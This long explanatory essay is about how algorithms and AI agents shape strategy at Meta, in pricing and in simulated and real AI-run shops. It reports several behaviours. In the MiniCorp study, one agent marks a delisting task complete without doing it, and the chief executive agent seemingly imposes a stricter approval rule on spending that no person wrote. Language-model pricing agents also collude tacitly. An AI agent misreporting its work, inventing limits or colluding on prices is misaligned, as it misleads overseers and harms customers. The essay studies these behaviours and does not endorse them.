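Seven years after Facebook promised to show people more from friends and family, Americans spent 17% of their time on it looking at friends' content. On Instagram, the figure was 7%. Both figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which Judge James Boasberg rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta, which owns both platforms, held a monopoly in personal social networking. Most of the time people once spent on friends' posts now goes to short videos by strangers, which Meta calls Reels.

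Boasberg attributed the shift to several causes, most of which Meta did not control. People with smartphones began to keep up with friends in group chats, and faster, cheaper mobile data let them watch video anywhere. Facebook friend lists filled up with people users had lost touch with. Public posting fell out of fashion, so Meta had fewer friends' posts to show. AI also became good enough to find, among millions of videos, one that would probably interest a user more than news from an old classmate. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, built its app on that ability.

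Meta's executives themselves decided to launch Reels. The company copied TikTok's format on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021 to keep its users, although Reels carries fewer advertisements and cost the company revenue in the short term. Seagate's managers had faced a similar choice over small disk drives and cancelled theirs. Meta may have chosen differently because its own users were already leaving for TikTok, whereas Seagate's customers had no interest in the new drives.

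Executives approved Reels, and a ranking program that predicts what will hold people's attention then gave it more and more room. When Meta withheld Reels from a control group on Instagram, people who had the feature spent almost 50% more time in the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using Instagram. Between early 2023 and early 2025, the share of time that Americans spent on Reels more than tripled on Instagram and more than doubled on Facebook. It would be hard to say when anyone decided that Facebook would no longer be mainly about friends.

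One of Meta's experiments suggests that the leaders had more freedom than this account implies. Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' content and others 20% less, and the time they spent hardly changed. Boasberg took this as a sign that users did not especially want more of it. The result also means that the company could have shown somewhat more with little effect on time spent. But the increase would have been small, because fewer than 15% of the posts in Facebook's main feed are now original posts by friends, and 20% more would bring the share to 18% at most.

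Executives have also overridden the ranking for whole categories of content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists several such interventions. Facebook gave less priority to media publishers in 2018, showed less civic content and stopped recommending political groups in 2021, blocked news in Australia for a time that year and in Canada from 2023, and removed its News tab in 2024. If Facebook could do this to news, it could have made similar changes to promote posts from friends or demote outrage.

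### What people watch and what they say they want

In the Meta case, users said in surveys that they wanted more from their friends, but their behavior favored Reels. Judge Boasberg relied on the behavior. That seems right for deciding which apps compete with each other, since a company loses business when people leave, whatever they say in surveys. It is harder to judge from behavior whether the feed serves its users, because the program was built to increase the time they spend on it.

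*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, compared feeds built from what participants said they wanted with a feed ordered to maximize engagement, such as clicks and comments. On a measure of overlap that gave most weight to the top positions, the feeds built on stated preferences were less similar to the engagement feed than a random ordering was. The engagement feed also gave less priority to trustworthy sources at the top.

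The two rankings overlapped less than chance would produce, whereas they should overlap more if engagement were a noisy sign of what people want. This suggests that for news, at least among these participants, the posts most likely to provoke a reaction were often ones they would have ranked low. The study does not show that they would have been more satisfied after a month with the other feed, or that they would have opened it as often.

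*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to testing satisfaction. Some participants described the feed they wanted in an interview, others filled in a structured form, and each then compared the resulting feed with a baseline. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. The feeds based on the form did no better than the baseline, with 33% of participants preferring the new feed and 28% the baseline. How a company asks users what they want evidently matters, but even after an interview more than a quarter preferred the baseline.

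A platform can also keep the same candidates and change only their order. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reordered posts from participants' own Twitter timelines according to values that people hold, and asked 141 participants to identify which of two unlabelled feeds followed a given value. Companies could add this reordering to their existing systems, but the engagement program would still choose the candidates. The invented site's eight makers of repair lessons would benefit only if that program had chosen their videos.

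### The courts on design

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reported. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become hooked as a child, according to the ABA Journal. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported.

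The verdict holds the companies responsible for their design, but negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a company can be negligent about a result that none of its executives wanted. A New Mexico jury's verdict against Meta a day earlier bears more directly on what the company knew. The state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about the dangers, and jurors found that it had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. They set the penalty at $375 million, PBS reported.

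The largest case was settled before a verdict. A coalition of 51 attorneys general had accused Meta of building features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and eight days later the coalition announced the settlement, described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment the same day, according to the Daily Journal.

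Under Meta's settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta may not show them like counts, must offer them a non-personalized feed, and must accept an independent auditor. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point' for reining in Big Tech* (2026) explains that $12 billion of the settlement money is certain and another $5 billion depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar settlements. The terms the attorney general listed do not require Meta to publish or change the weights in its ranking formula. Unless a teenager chooses the non-personalized feed, Meta still decides what the formula rewards during those two hours.

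The FTC has appealed its loss in the antitrust case, and in August 2026 Meta asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). The dispute is about the boundaries of a market, so the findings on how people spend their time will probably remain useful whichever side wins, although they rest heavily on Meta's own data and its executives' testimony.

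### Did anyone choose the content?

This record can be read as showing that the strategy was deliberate, because executives picked the objective. YouTube's experience strongly supports this reading. A change to what the program rewarded cut views by a fifth in a day. If goals made no important difference once the operator was in place, as the strong form of the thesis holds, a new objective should have changed little. Facebook's surveys, its launch of Reels and its repeated demotions of news also show that its leaders knew how to steer the platform and did so when they cared about the result.

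On the other reading, the content mix followed from billions of rankings that nobody reviewed, and the Facebook documents are the best evidence for this. Nobody at the company asked a Polish party to attack its opponents or BuzzFeed to publish posts about race. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together but did not understand how the change might backfire. The program did not produce the strategy by itself either. Like the scheduler in the furniture factory, it maximized the score it had, and the parties and publishers worked out what would score well.

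The two readings are compatible if the stated goal is distinguished from the weights. Facebook could have made the same announcement about meaningful interaction and given a significant comment three points instead of 30. The comments on BuzzFeed's post would then have been worth 48,000 likes instead of 480,000, and publishers would have had much less reason to provoke them. Setting the weights in a ranked feed therefore influences the content far more than writing the mission does. At Facebook, the chief executive set the mission, but the weights came out of surveys, data analysis and tests.

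The balance between the readings also changes over time. In early 2018 the turn toward outrage was emergent, because the company had intended something close to the opposite. By April 2020 Zuckerberg had heard the problem described and declined to apply a proposed remedy widely. He mostly left the outrage alone, like a leader who knowingly lets people step outside an umbrella strategy. From then on it is difficult to call the pattern unintended, even if nobody at Facebook would have proposed it at the start.

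He could make that choice only because people had looked beyond the figures that Facebook tracked most closely. Those figures were not very worrying, since the number of daily users was mostly improving and comments were falling more slowly than before. The company learned about the Polish parties because some of its researchers had travelled to Europe to talk to them.

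## Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Pricing offers a cleaner test than Facebook's feed of whether routine machine decisions can add up to a strategy nobody intended. Many people shaped the feed, from the staff who set its weights to the parties and publishers who adapted to them. A price, by contrast, is a single number, economic theory predicts where it should settle if firms compete, and a researcher can run the same market a thousand times.

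Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make, and a program sets each firm's price. In every period, both programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, then observe the rival's price and their own profit. Each program pursues only its own firm's long-run profit. It starts with no information about customers or the rival, and the two programs cannot communicate.

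If 100 customers arrive in each period, the market's demand formula gives these profits:

| Price that both firms charge | Profit of each firm | What the price represents |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $22.30 | Competition: neither firm can gain by changing its price alone |
| $1.78 | $32.30 | A typical price that the programs reached |
| $1.92 | $33.75 | Monopoly: what a single owner of both firms would charge |

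Both firms earn more when they charge $1.78 than when they charge $1.47, but each has an incentive to undercut the other. A firm that cuts its price from $1.78 to $1.60 while its rival stays at $1.78 earns about $35.50 in that period instead of $32.30. This incentive normally pushes prices down.

### How the programs learned

The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, meaning every pair of prices the two firms might have charged last time, and a column for every price it could charge now. That makes 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program revises one entry:

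new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit now + δ × best entry for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and δ is the value today of a dollar earned next period. Suppose the entry for cutting the price stands at $640. The cut earns $35.50 at once but leads to a situation whose best entry is only $600. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the entry falls to about $635, so the program is less likely to repeat the cut.

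The program usually charges the price with the highest entry. To learn, it also picks prices at random, very often at first and hardly ever by the end.

In the main experiment, the programs' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the figure stayed between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

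### What happened after a price cut

High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned not to compete, because a program that never discovered the benefits of undercutting would also charge high prices. So once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period and let the other respond.

The other program cut its own price in the next period, typically from $1.78 to about $1.54, however large the forced cut had been. The first program, now free to choose again, charged about the same. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. At those prices, a firm that had cut to $1.60 would have gained about $3 in the first period and lost about $7 in the second, with smaller losses until prices recovered. Cutting the price was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

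Programs that could not remember earlier prices, and so could not retaliate, priced close to the competitive level, as did programs that gave no weight to future profit. The high prices in the main experiment therefore depended on each program responding to the other's price cuts with its own. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is also a realized strategy in Mintzberg's sense, although no person had planned it and neither program contained a plan.

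### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations have to disclose their prices, but nobody publishes a list of those that use the software, so the team had to infer which ones did.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the team's members, describe the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to the oil price and to local weather. It counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

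Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. To avoid this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because the brand's headquarters often supports new technology for reasons unrelated to any one station.

On this estimate, adopting the software raised margins by about 15%. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. Better demand prediction alone should have helped lone stations too, so the pattern suggests the software weakened competition. Where all stations adopted, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

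The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In an earlier draft, Assad and the others estimated the effect at 9% overall and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. The study also could not identify the software. If competing stations bought from the same supplier, its program might have coordinated their prices using data from all of them, rather than separate programs learning to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved. They also report suppliers' claims that a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention.

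### Language models as price setters

Programs like those in the 2020 experiment have to learn each market from scratch, but a language model is already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each firm in nearly the same two-firm market. In each of 300 periods, an agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions gave top priority to long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the rival. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

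Small changes in the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. One added that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. Agents under both instructions already knew that a lower price sells more, and said so in all 20 trials, so the reminder seems to have changed what they attended to rather than what they knew.

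Some agents' notes suggested concern about a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about four cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The effects were small, and only 239 of roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so the concern is probably one cause among several.

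Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the first instruction. The average price was $1.79. Profits were lower than one would expect at that price, but still well above the competitive level.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the market to four firms and gave them the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. Each market ran for 200 periods. The table shows how far profits rose from the competitive level toward the monopoly level when every firm in a market used the same kind of program.

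| Study | Price setter | Firms | Share of the way to monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning | 2 | 85% |
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning | 4 | 56% |
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 2 | 43% |
| Lee | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 79% |
| Lee | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 | 72% |
| Lee | DeepSeek Flash | 4 | 24% |
| Lee | GPT-5 nano | 4 | None |

GPT-5 nano did not compete either. Its prices drifted above the monopoly level, which drove customers away and hurt the firms as well. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably lower prices. In mixed markets, the Gemini agents tended to set the high price, and the Claude and DeepSeek agents earned more by charging slightly less.

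These agents could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues note that when agents in a simulated vending contest had other ways to communicate, they used those to collude.

### Slow learning, settings and too little exploring

At middling settings, the 2020 programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when they paired each trained program with a new opponent, profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, because the programs had learned to coordinate with a particular partner. Profits recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. Slow learning is much less of an objection for language models, which reach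 high prices within a few hundred periods.

The results also depend on the kind of program. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) matched seven standard learning programs other than Q-learning against each other and against copies of themselves, in a market where the cheaper firm wins every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price. This does not refute the 2020 result for Q-learning, but it does show that most such programs do not learn to keep prices high.

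How language models compete depends partly on how a firm sets them up. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they read the full record of rival prices and chose one price each period. Agents that worked from summaries and revised a set of price probabilities only every 25 periods moved toward competition. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents using GPT-5-mini raised prices by 57% and those using DeepSeek-R1 by 22%, but a plain instruction not to collude left patient agents' prices 29% below the baseline. Lee cites a contrary result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In that study, outside enforcement reduced collusion but a written prohibition did not.

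This sensitivity is a good reason not to predict that AI pricing will raise prices everywhere. It is less reassuring for a firm that uses the software, because whoever chooses the model, the wording and the data it sees may be unknowingly deciding whether the firm competes. The plain instruction, where it works, also counts against the strong form of the thesis, because the people at the top can write it.

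A third objection is that the programs may only appear to collude. Lee's review of the dispute cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who showed that prices can look collusive because programs explored too little. A program that rarely tries a low price may never learn that low prices are profitable.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. In their experiments, profits tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot. In about half of the main experiment's runs, each program ended up making the best possible response to the other, and the rest came close. The programs' retaliation after a forced price cut is also hard to explain as ignorance. But these checks apply only to the programs tested, and the later critics are probably right about some others.

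A high price affects customers the same way whether it results from retaliation or from an algorithm trying too few prices. The cause matters to the firm because it affects how long high prices can last. A rival can profit from undercutting an algorithm that has overlooked low prices, but it gains little by undercutting one that retaliates at once.

### A policy that nobody announced

Suppose the retail chain's board announces that it will compete hard on price, then tells an agent to price sandwiches to maximize long-run profit. The shop across the street gives its own agent the same instruction. Whenever either shop cuts its price, the other matches it by the afternoon, and after a few weeks both agents stop cutting prices. Sandwiches that would have sold for $4.40 now sell for $5.30. Each price is a reasonable response to the other shop's price, and the two companies have not communicated.

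The chain's policy of not competing is then a de facto strategy. It is also emergent in the strict sense if the agents are like the Q-learning programs. If an agent wrote in its notes that it should avoid a price war, then the agent planned the policy, even though the board did not. Either way, the chain could not have produced the pattern alone, because a rival also had to stop cutting prices, as happened in the German markets with two or three stations.

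US enforcers are applying existing antitrust law to pricing software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). In July 2026, a federal appeals court found it plausible that Atlantic City casino hotels had broken that law by sharing a pricing program (何, *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, 2026). The law is harder to apply when separate programs arrive at high prices without any agreement. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that simply adopting such software would not break competition law in most jurisdictions.

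The experiments do not show how often this happens outside the laboratory, and the petrol study covers one product in one country. But they do show that it can happen without anyone deciding it should. A company's board minutes, annual report and instructions to its agent could all describe it as competing on price, while its price record, especially what followed each cut, showed that it did not.

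## What AI agents do when they run a business

Researchers have had language models run whole companies as well as set prices. Most of these companies were simulated, but a few were real. In terms of S = f(G, O, E), researchers can use these trials to change either the agent or its instructions while keeping the other the same.

### A simulated company that needed permission to lose money

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retailer that sells phone chargers and similar goods. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hold permanent jobs, including chief executive, finance lead, advertising lead and supply lead. Each agent can propose only the kinds of decision that belong to its job, chosen from a fixed list.

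Each week, the simulator gives the agents raw business records, such as sales and advertising costs. The agents analyse these, message each other and send proposals to the chief executive agent, which accepts or rejects each one. When no agent has work left, the simulator carries out the accepted decisions, calculates how customers and competitors respond, and produces the next week's records. Agents can set prices and advertising budgets but not demand or profit.

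New products start at a disadvantage in this market. Simulated customers tend to click on search results near the top, and rankings depend partly on past clicks and sales, which competitors have already collected for 26 weeks. Advertising can put a new product in front of customers, and the resulting sales improve its unpaid ranking, but the benefit comes late. When Zeng and colleagues tested the market, each extra dollar of advertising had brought back only 53 cents by the end of the test.

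They then ran the company twice from the same starting point. In one run, they told the chief executive, finance and advertising agents to tolerate early advertising losses so the company could learn about the market and build up sales that didn't come from ads. In the other, they gave no such guidance.

| Over 26 weeks | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | About $1,700 | About $50 |
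| Revenue | About $31,000 | Under $200 |
| Gross profit before advertising | $3,645 | $43 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

These figures leave out refunds, written-off stock and overheads, so even the guided company may not have made money. It spent about $100 a week on advertising in weeks 2 to 12 and averaged roughly $40 a week after that. The unguided agents behaved much like Seagate's managers with the small disk drive. Early returns were poor, so the agents almost stopped spending, and without spending the returns could not improve.

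The result counts against the strong form of the thesis, because changing only the instructions, with the same agents and market, raised revenue more than 150-fold. But Zeng and colleagues had built the market, so they were well placed to know that early advertising could pay off. An owner would have to know or guess this before giving the same instruction.

The comparison also rests on one run of each kind, and runs can differ a lot. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, ran the same simulated business five times. It went bankrupt twice, yet on average it ended with seven times its starting money. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the 150-fold gap, but a second pair of runs might have produced a much smaller one.

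The agents did come up with one practice that no prompt had described. In week 11 of the guided run, the agent in charge of listings noticed that shoppers who searched for certain phrases, such as one about fast charging for the Pixel 9 phone, bought more often. It added those words to a charger's title, and the charger's weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 at an unchanged price of $24.95. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with advertising, where the agents accepted losses only after someone told them to.

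The new title's effect is uncertain, because no parallel run kept the old title. The gain also can't have lasted, because selling 189 of the chargers a week for the remaining 15 weeks would have brought in about $70,000, more than twice what the whole company earned in half a year.

Only 11% of the 30,248 tasks that Zeng and colleagues recorded in this company came from an agent's own plan. Another 58% were left over from the week before, and 31% came from a colleague's message. The chief executive agent rejected 29% of proposals about restocking and logistics and 25% of those about advertising and pricing, but only 13% of those about faulty goods. Its instructions did not tell it to be stricter about spending. The spending proposals may have been worse. If they weren't, the agent had added a rule to the structural context that no person had written, which made proposals for growth harder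 to get approved than cautious ones.

The company's records could also mislead a human reader. The supply lead once found 19 out-of-stock products still listed for sale and asked a colleague to take them down. The colleague sent detailed replies full of data and marked the task complete, but took nothing down.

### Eighteen models with the same goal

Fan and colleagues also compared different agents given the same instructions. Each of 18 models got ¥100,000 and a simulated year to end up with as much money as possible. A model could run up to four online stores at once and had to bargain with suppliers, about a quarter of whom were frauds. Customers and suppliers followed fixed rules, so the differences between runs came almost entirely from the agents. The table shows averages over five runs.

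| Model | Final assets | Purchasing money that went to frauds | Tool calls in the year | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.5% | 3,668 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 3.5% | 1,469 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 16.6% | 3,143 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.1% | 1,023 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 20.1% | 1,076 | 4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 ran very different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol opened or reopened stores nine times a year on average. Its high prices raised its return rate by about 4.5 percentage points, and it paid ¥1.62 million in refunds. When it approached a fraudulent supplier, it placed an order 31.7% of the time, compared with 4% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also got better prices from honest suppliers than any other model, and it finished in the middle of the ranking. An owner who cared about unhappy customers might have preferred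 Opus 4.7's company, but the instruction was only about money.

Some of this is a difference in skill rather than strategy. Delivery speed is a clearer case of strategy. Fast delivery doubles the shipping bill but cuts returns by a quarter, so neither speed is simply a mistake. In 72 of the 88 runs that sold anything, the agent sent at least 98% of its parcels at a single speed. Yet for nine models, the share sent by fast delivery varied by more than 30 percentage points between runs. With the same instructions, the same model could use mostly fast delivery in one run and mostly standard delivery in the next, apparently because of what it happened to choose early on.

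This weakens the idea that an owner can control strategy by picking the right agent. Owners who know a model's average score could predict roughly how much money it would make, but not always what kind of shop it would run.

Newer models also differ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had five models run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, using a prompt that explained the costs but prescribed no strategy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept its machines about a third full and wasted almost nothing, but machines stood empty on a quarter of all machine-days. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept its machines 82% full and wasted the most. Starting from 40,000 yuan, Claude averaged 103,000 and DeepSeek 134,000. A simple program that followed fixed stocking rules reached 211,000, and only GPT-6.1 Sol beat it, with 309,000.

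Since the fixed rules beat four of the five models, much of the variety in *AutoVend* probably comes from mistakes. If so, better models might converge on whatever pays best, and strategy would then depend more on the market than on the choice of agent. Three runs per model in a single simulated world aren't enough to settle this.

### Drift over a simulated year

An agent can also gradually stop pursuing the goal. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models an online shop with 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan deposit and room for 50 products, chosen from almost 99,000 real ones. The goal was to maximize net assets after 365 simulated days. Three people who had never run an online shop averaged about 218,000 yuan. The best combination of model and supporting software averaged 59,000, or 27% as much.

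Several agents lost direction in ways the final figure does not show. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and it took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 working sessions. Qwen3.7-Max was active in 68% of its sessions in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last, and checking on supplies made up a growing share of its activity.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. Each product actually had its own separate demand, so every removal lost sales. The agent kept following its theory, and the shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Anyone reading the product list month by month would have seen a consistent strategy of specialization, but no owner had asked for it and the reasoning behind it was false.

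Both the human sellers and the AI agents began with cheap goods because they had little cash. As the human sellers grew, they raised the average cost of the goods they stocked from 43–53 yuan at the start to 59–91 yuan in the last three months, and they went back to cheaper goods when expensive ones sold badly. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 stayed at much the same prices all year, keeping a strategy suited to a shop with little cash even after they had more.

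GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own pricing rule in its first session. It priced 50 products at 1.7 times cost or cost plus 6 yuan, whichever was higher, and rounded up to a price ending in 0.9. An item that cost 5 yuan would sell for 11.9, a markup of 138%, and one that cost 40 would sell for 68.9, a markup of 72%. A shopkeeper might well have written this sensible rule, but it also commits the shop to being relatively expensive for cheap goods.

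The software around the model mattered too. Qwen3.7-Max averaged 21,000 yuan with a bare set of tools and 59,000 with software that added planning, memory and the ability to run code. Results with the added software varied widely between runs, so the true gap may be smaller. Whoever sets up the agent chooses this software, which gives owners some influence even if they never discuss products.

The chief-executive benchmark by Dai and colleagues tested a shorter kind of decision, moving capital between business units. All five models scored highest on producing plans that obeyed the rules (79 to 93 out of 100) and lowest on judging how boldly to move money (58 to 70). Models that engaged more with their advisers' conflicting views tended to act less decisively.

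Agents are not always as timid with money as this and the unguided MiniCorp run suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol spent $50 on advertising in half a year at MiniCorp, but in Fan and colleagues' market it ordered freely, kept a thin cash reserve and multiplied its starting money fourteenfold. One possible reason is that a chief executive had to approve every expense at MiniCorp, whereas a single agent decided alone in the other market. If so, how an owner organizes the agents may affect the strategy as much as which model they use.

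### Three real businesses

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has been involved in several real businesses run by AI agents. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office run by a Claude model nicknamed Claudius. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms of the arrangement. The same month, Andon Labs launched a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

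| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owners specified | Run a profitable shop, not necessarily with snacks | Open a store and make a profit, with $100,000 and a three-year lease | Run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, with $21,000 |
| What the agent chose | Stock, prices, suppliers, a pre-order service | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours, a mural artist, staff | Staff, wholesalers, supplies, outdoor seating |
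| How people intervened | Stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble | Employed the staff and reviewed a dismissal | Served customers and cut the menu when bread ran out |
| Latest reported state | Few loss-making weeks by December 2025 | No profit by August 2026 | No profit by November 2026 |

In the first phase of Project Vend, the AI agent Claudius lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, which could set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Seymour Cash announced a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, banned prices with a margin below 50% and required its approval for every financial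 decision.

Under Cash, the shop's chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On a $10 item, a 25% discount costs the shop $2.50 and a full refund costs $10, so one full refund cancels the saving from avoiding four such discounts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

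Claudius did better after Anthropic made it check the cost and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This procedure led it to raise its prices and make more realistic promises. The improvement can't be attributed to the procedure alone, because the models and tools changed at about the same time. Still, it fits research on resource allocation in human firms, which found that approval rules often shaped behavior more than targets did.

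People still had to step in when the agents made mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a fixed-price contract for January onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a vote on the chief executive agent's name, Claudius announced that an employee had been elected to the job, and the project's overseers had to put Cash back in charge. When *The Wall Street Journal* installed its own machine, reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

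Luna had more freedom than Claudius, and filled its shop with books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and decide whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Without the lab's prompting the employee might have kept the job, though the episode is usually told as a story about a machine firing a person. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* covers the reaction among the remaining staff.

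A September Slashdot headline about a reporter's visit to Andon Market described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. This may not worry its owners much. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the startup, and acknowledged that reporting on it helped. If publicity is the real aim, the owners do not need Luna to meet the stated goal of making a profit, and the losses are a marketing cost.

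Mona, an AI agent running a café in Stockholm, set up the electricity, internet and wholesale accounts competently. Then it ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona forgot orders once they dropped out of the text it could still read. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

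The café and Andon Market run on models that the AI companies have since surpassed, so their losses are weak evidence of what the strongest agents of late 2026 could earn. The two businesses are better evidence of who made which decisions.

### Filling in a goal or departing from a strategy

An initiative originates strategy only if it lies outside the organization's current concept of its strategy, wins resources, and changes what the organization later treats as its strategy. Luna's choice of books and candles won resources easily, because the owners had already handed over the money, and it determined what the shop became. But the choice did not depart from any earlier concept of the shop, because Andon Labs had said only that the shop should be a store and make a profit.

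Andon Market's owners gave Luna an open goal and left the choice of products to the agent, as a board might leave it to a new chief executive. This transferred strategy directly. The strong form of the thesis concerns a less visible transfer, in which small operating decisions add up to a strategy that differs from the one people have stated. The Andon Market case can't be used to test that, because the owners didn't state a strategy. In Stockholm they stated a little more by choosing a café, so Mona had less to decide.

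At MiniCorp the guidance did amount to a stated strategy of accepting losses now in exchange for later sales that don't come from ads. Rewriting the titles served that strategy by improving unpaid search results, so it was an induced initiative even though nobody had asked for it. Zeng and colleagues call the behavior emergent because the prompts did not specify it, but an employee can also find a better way to carry out a plan without changing the plan.

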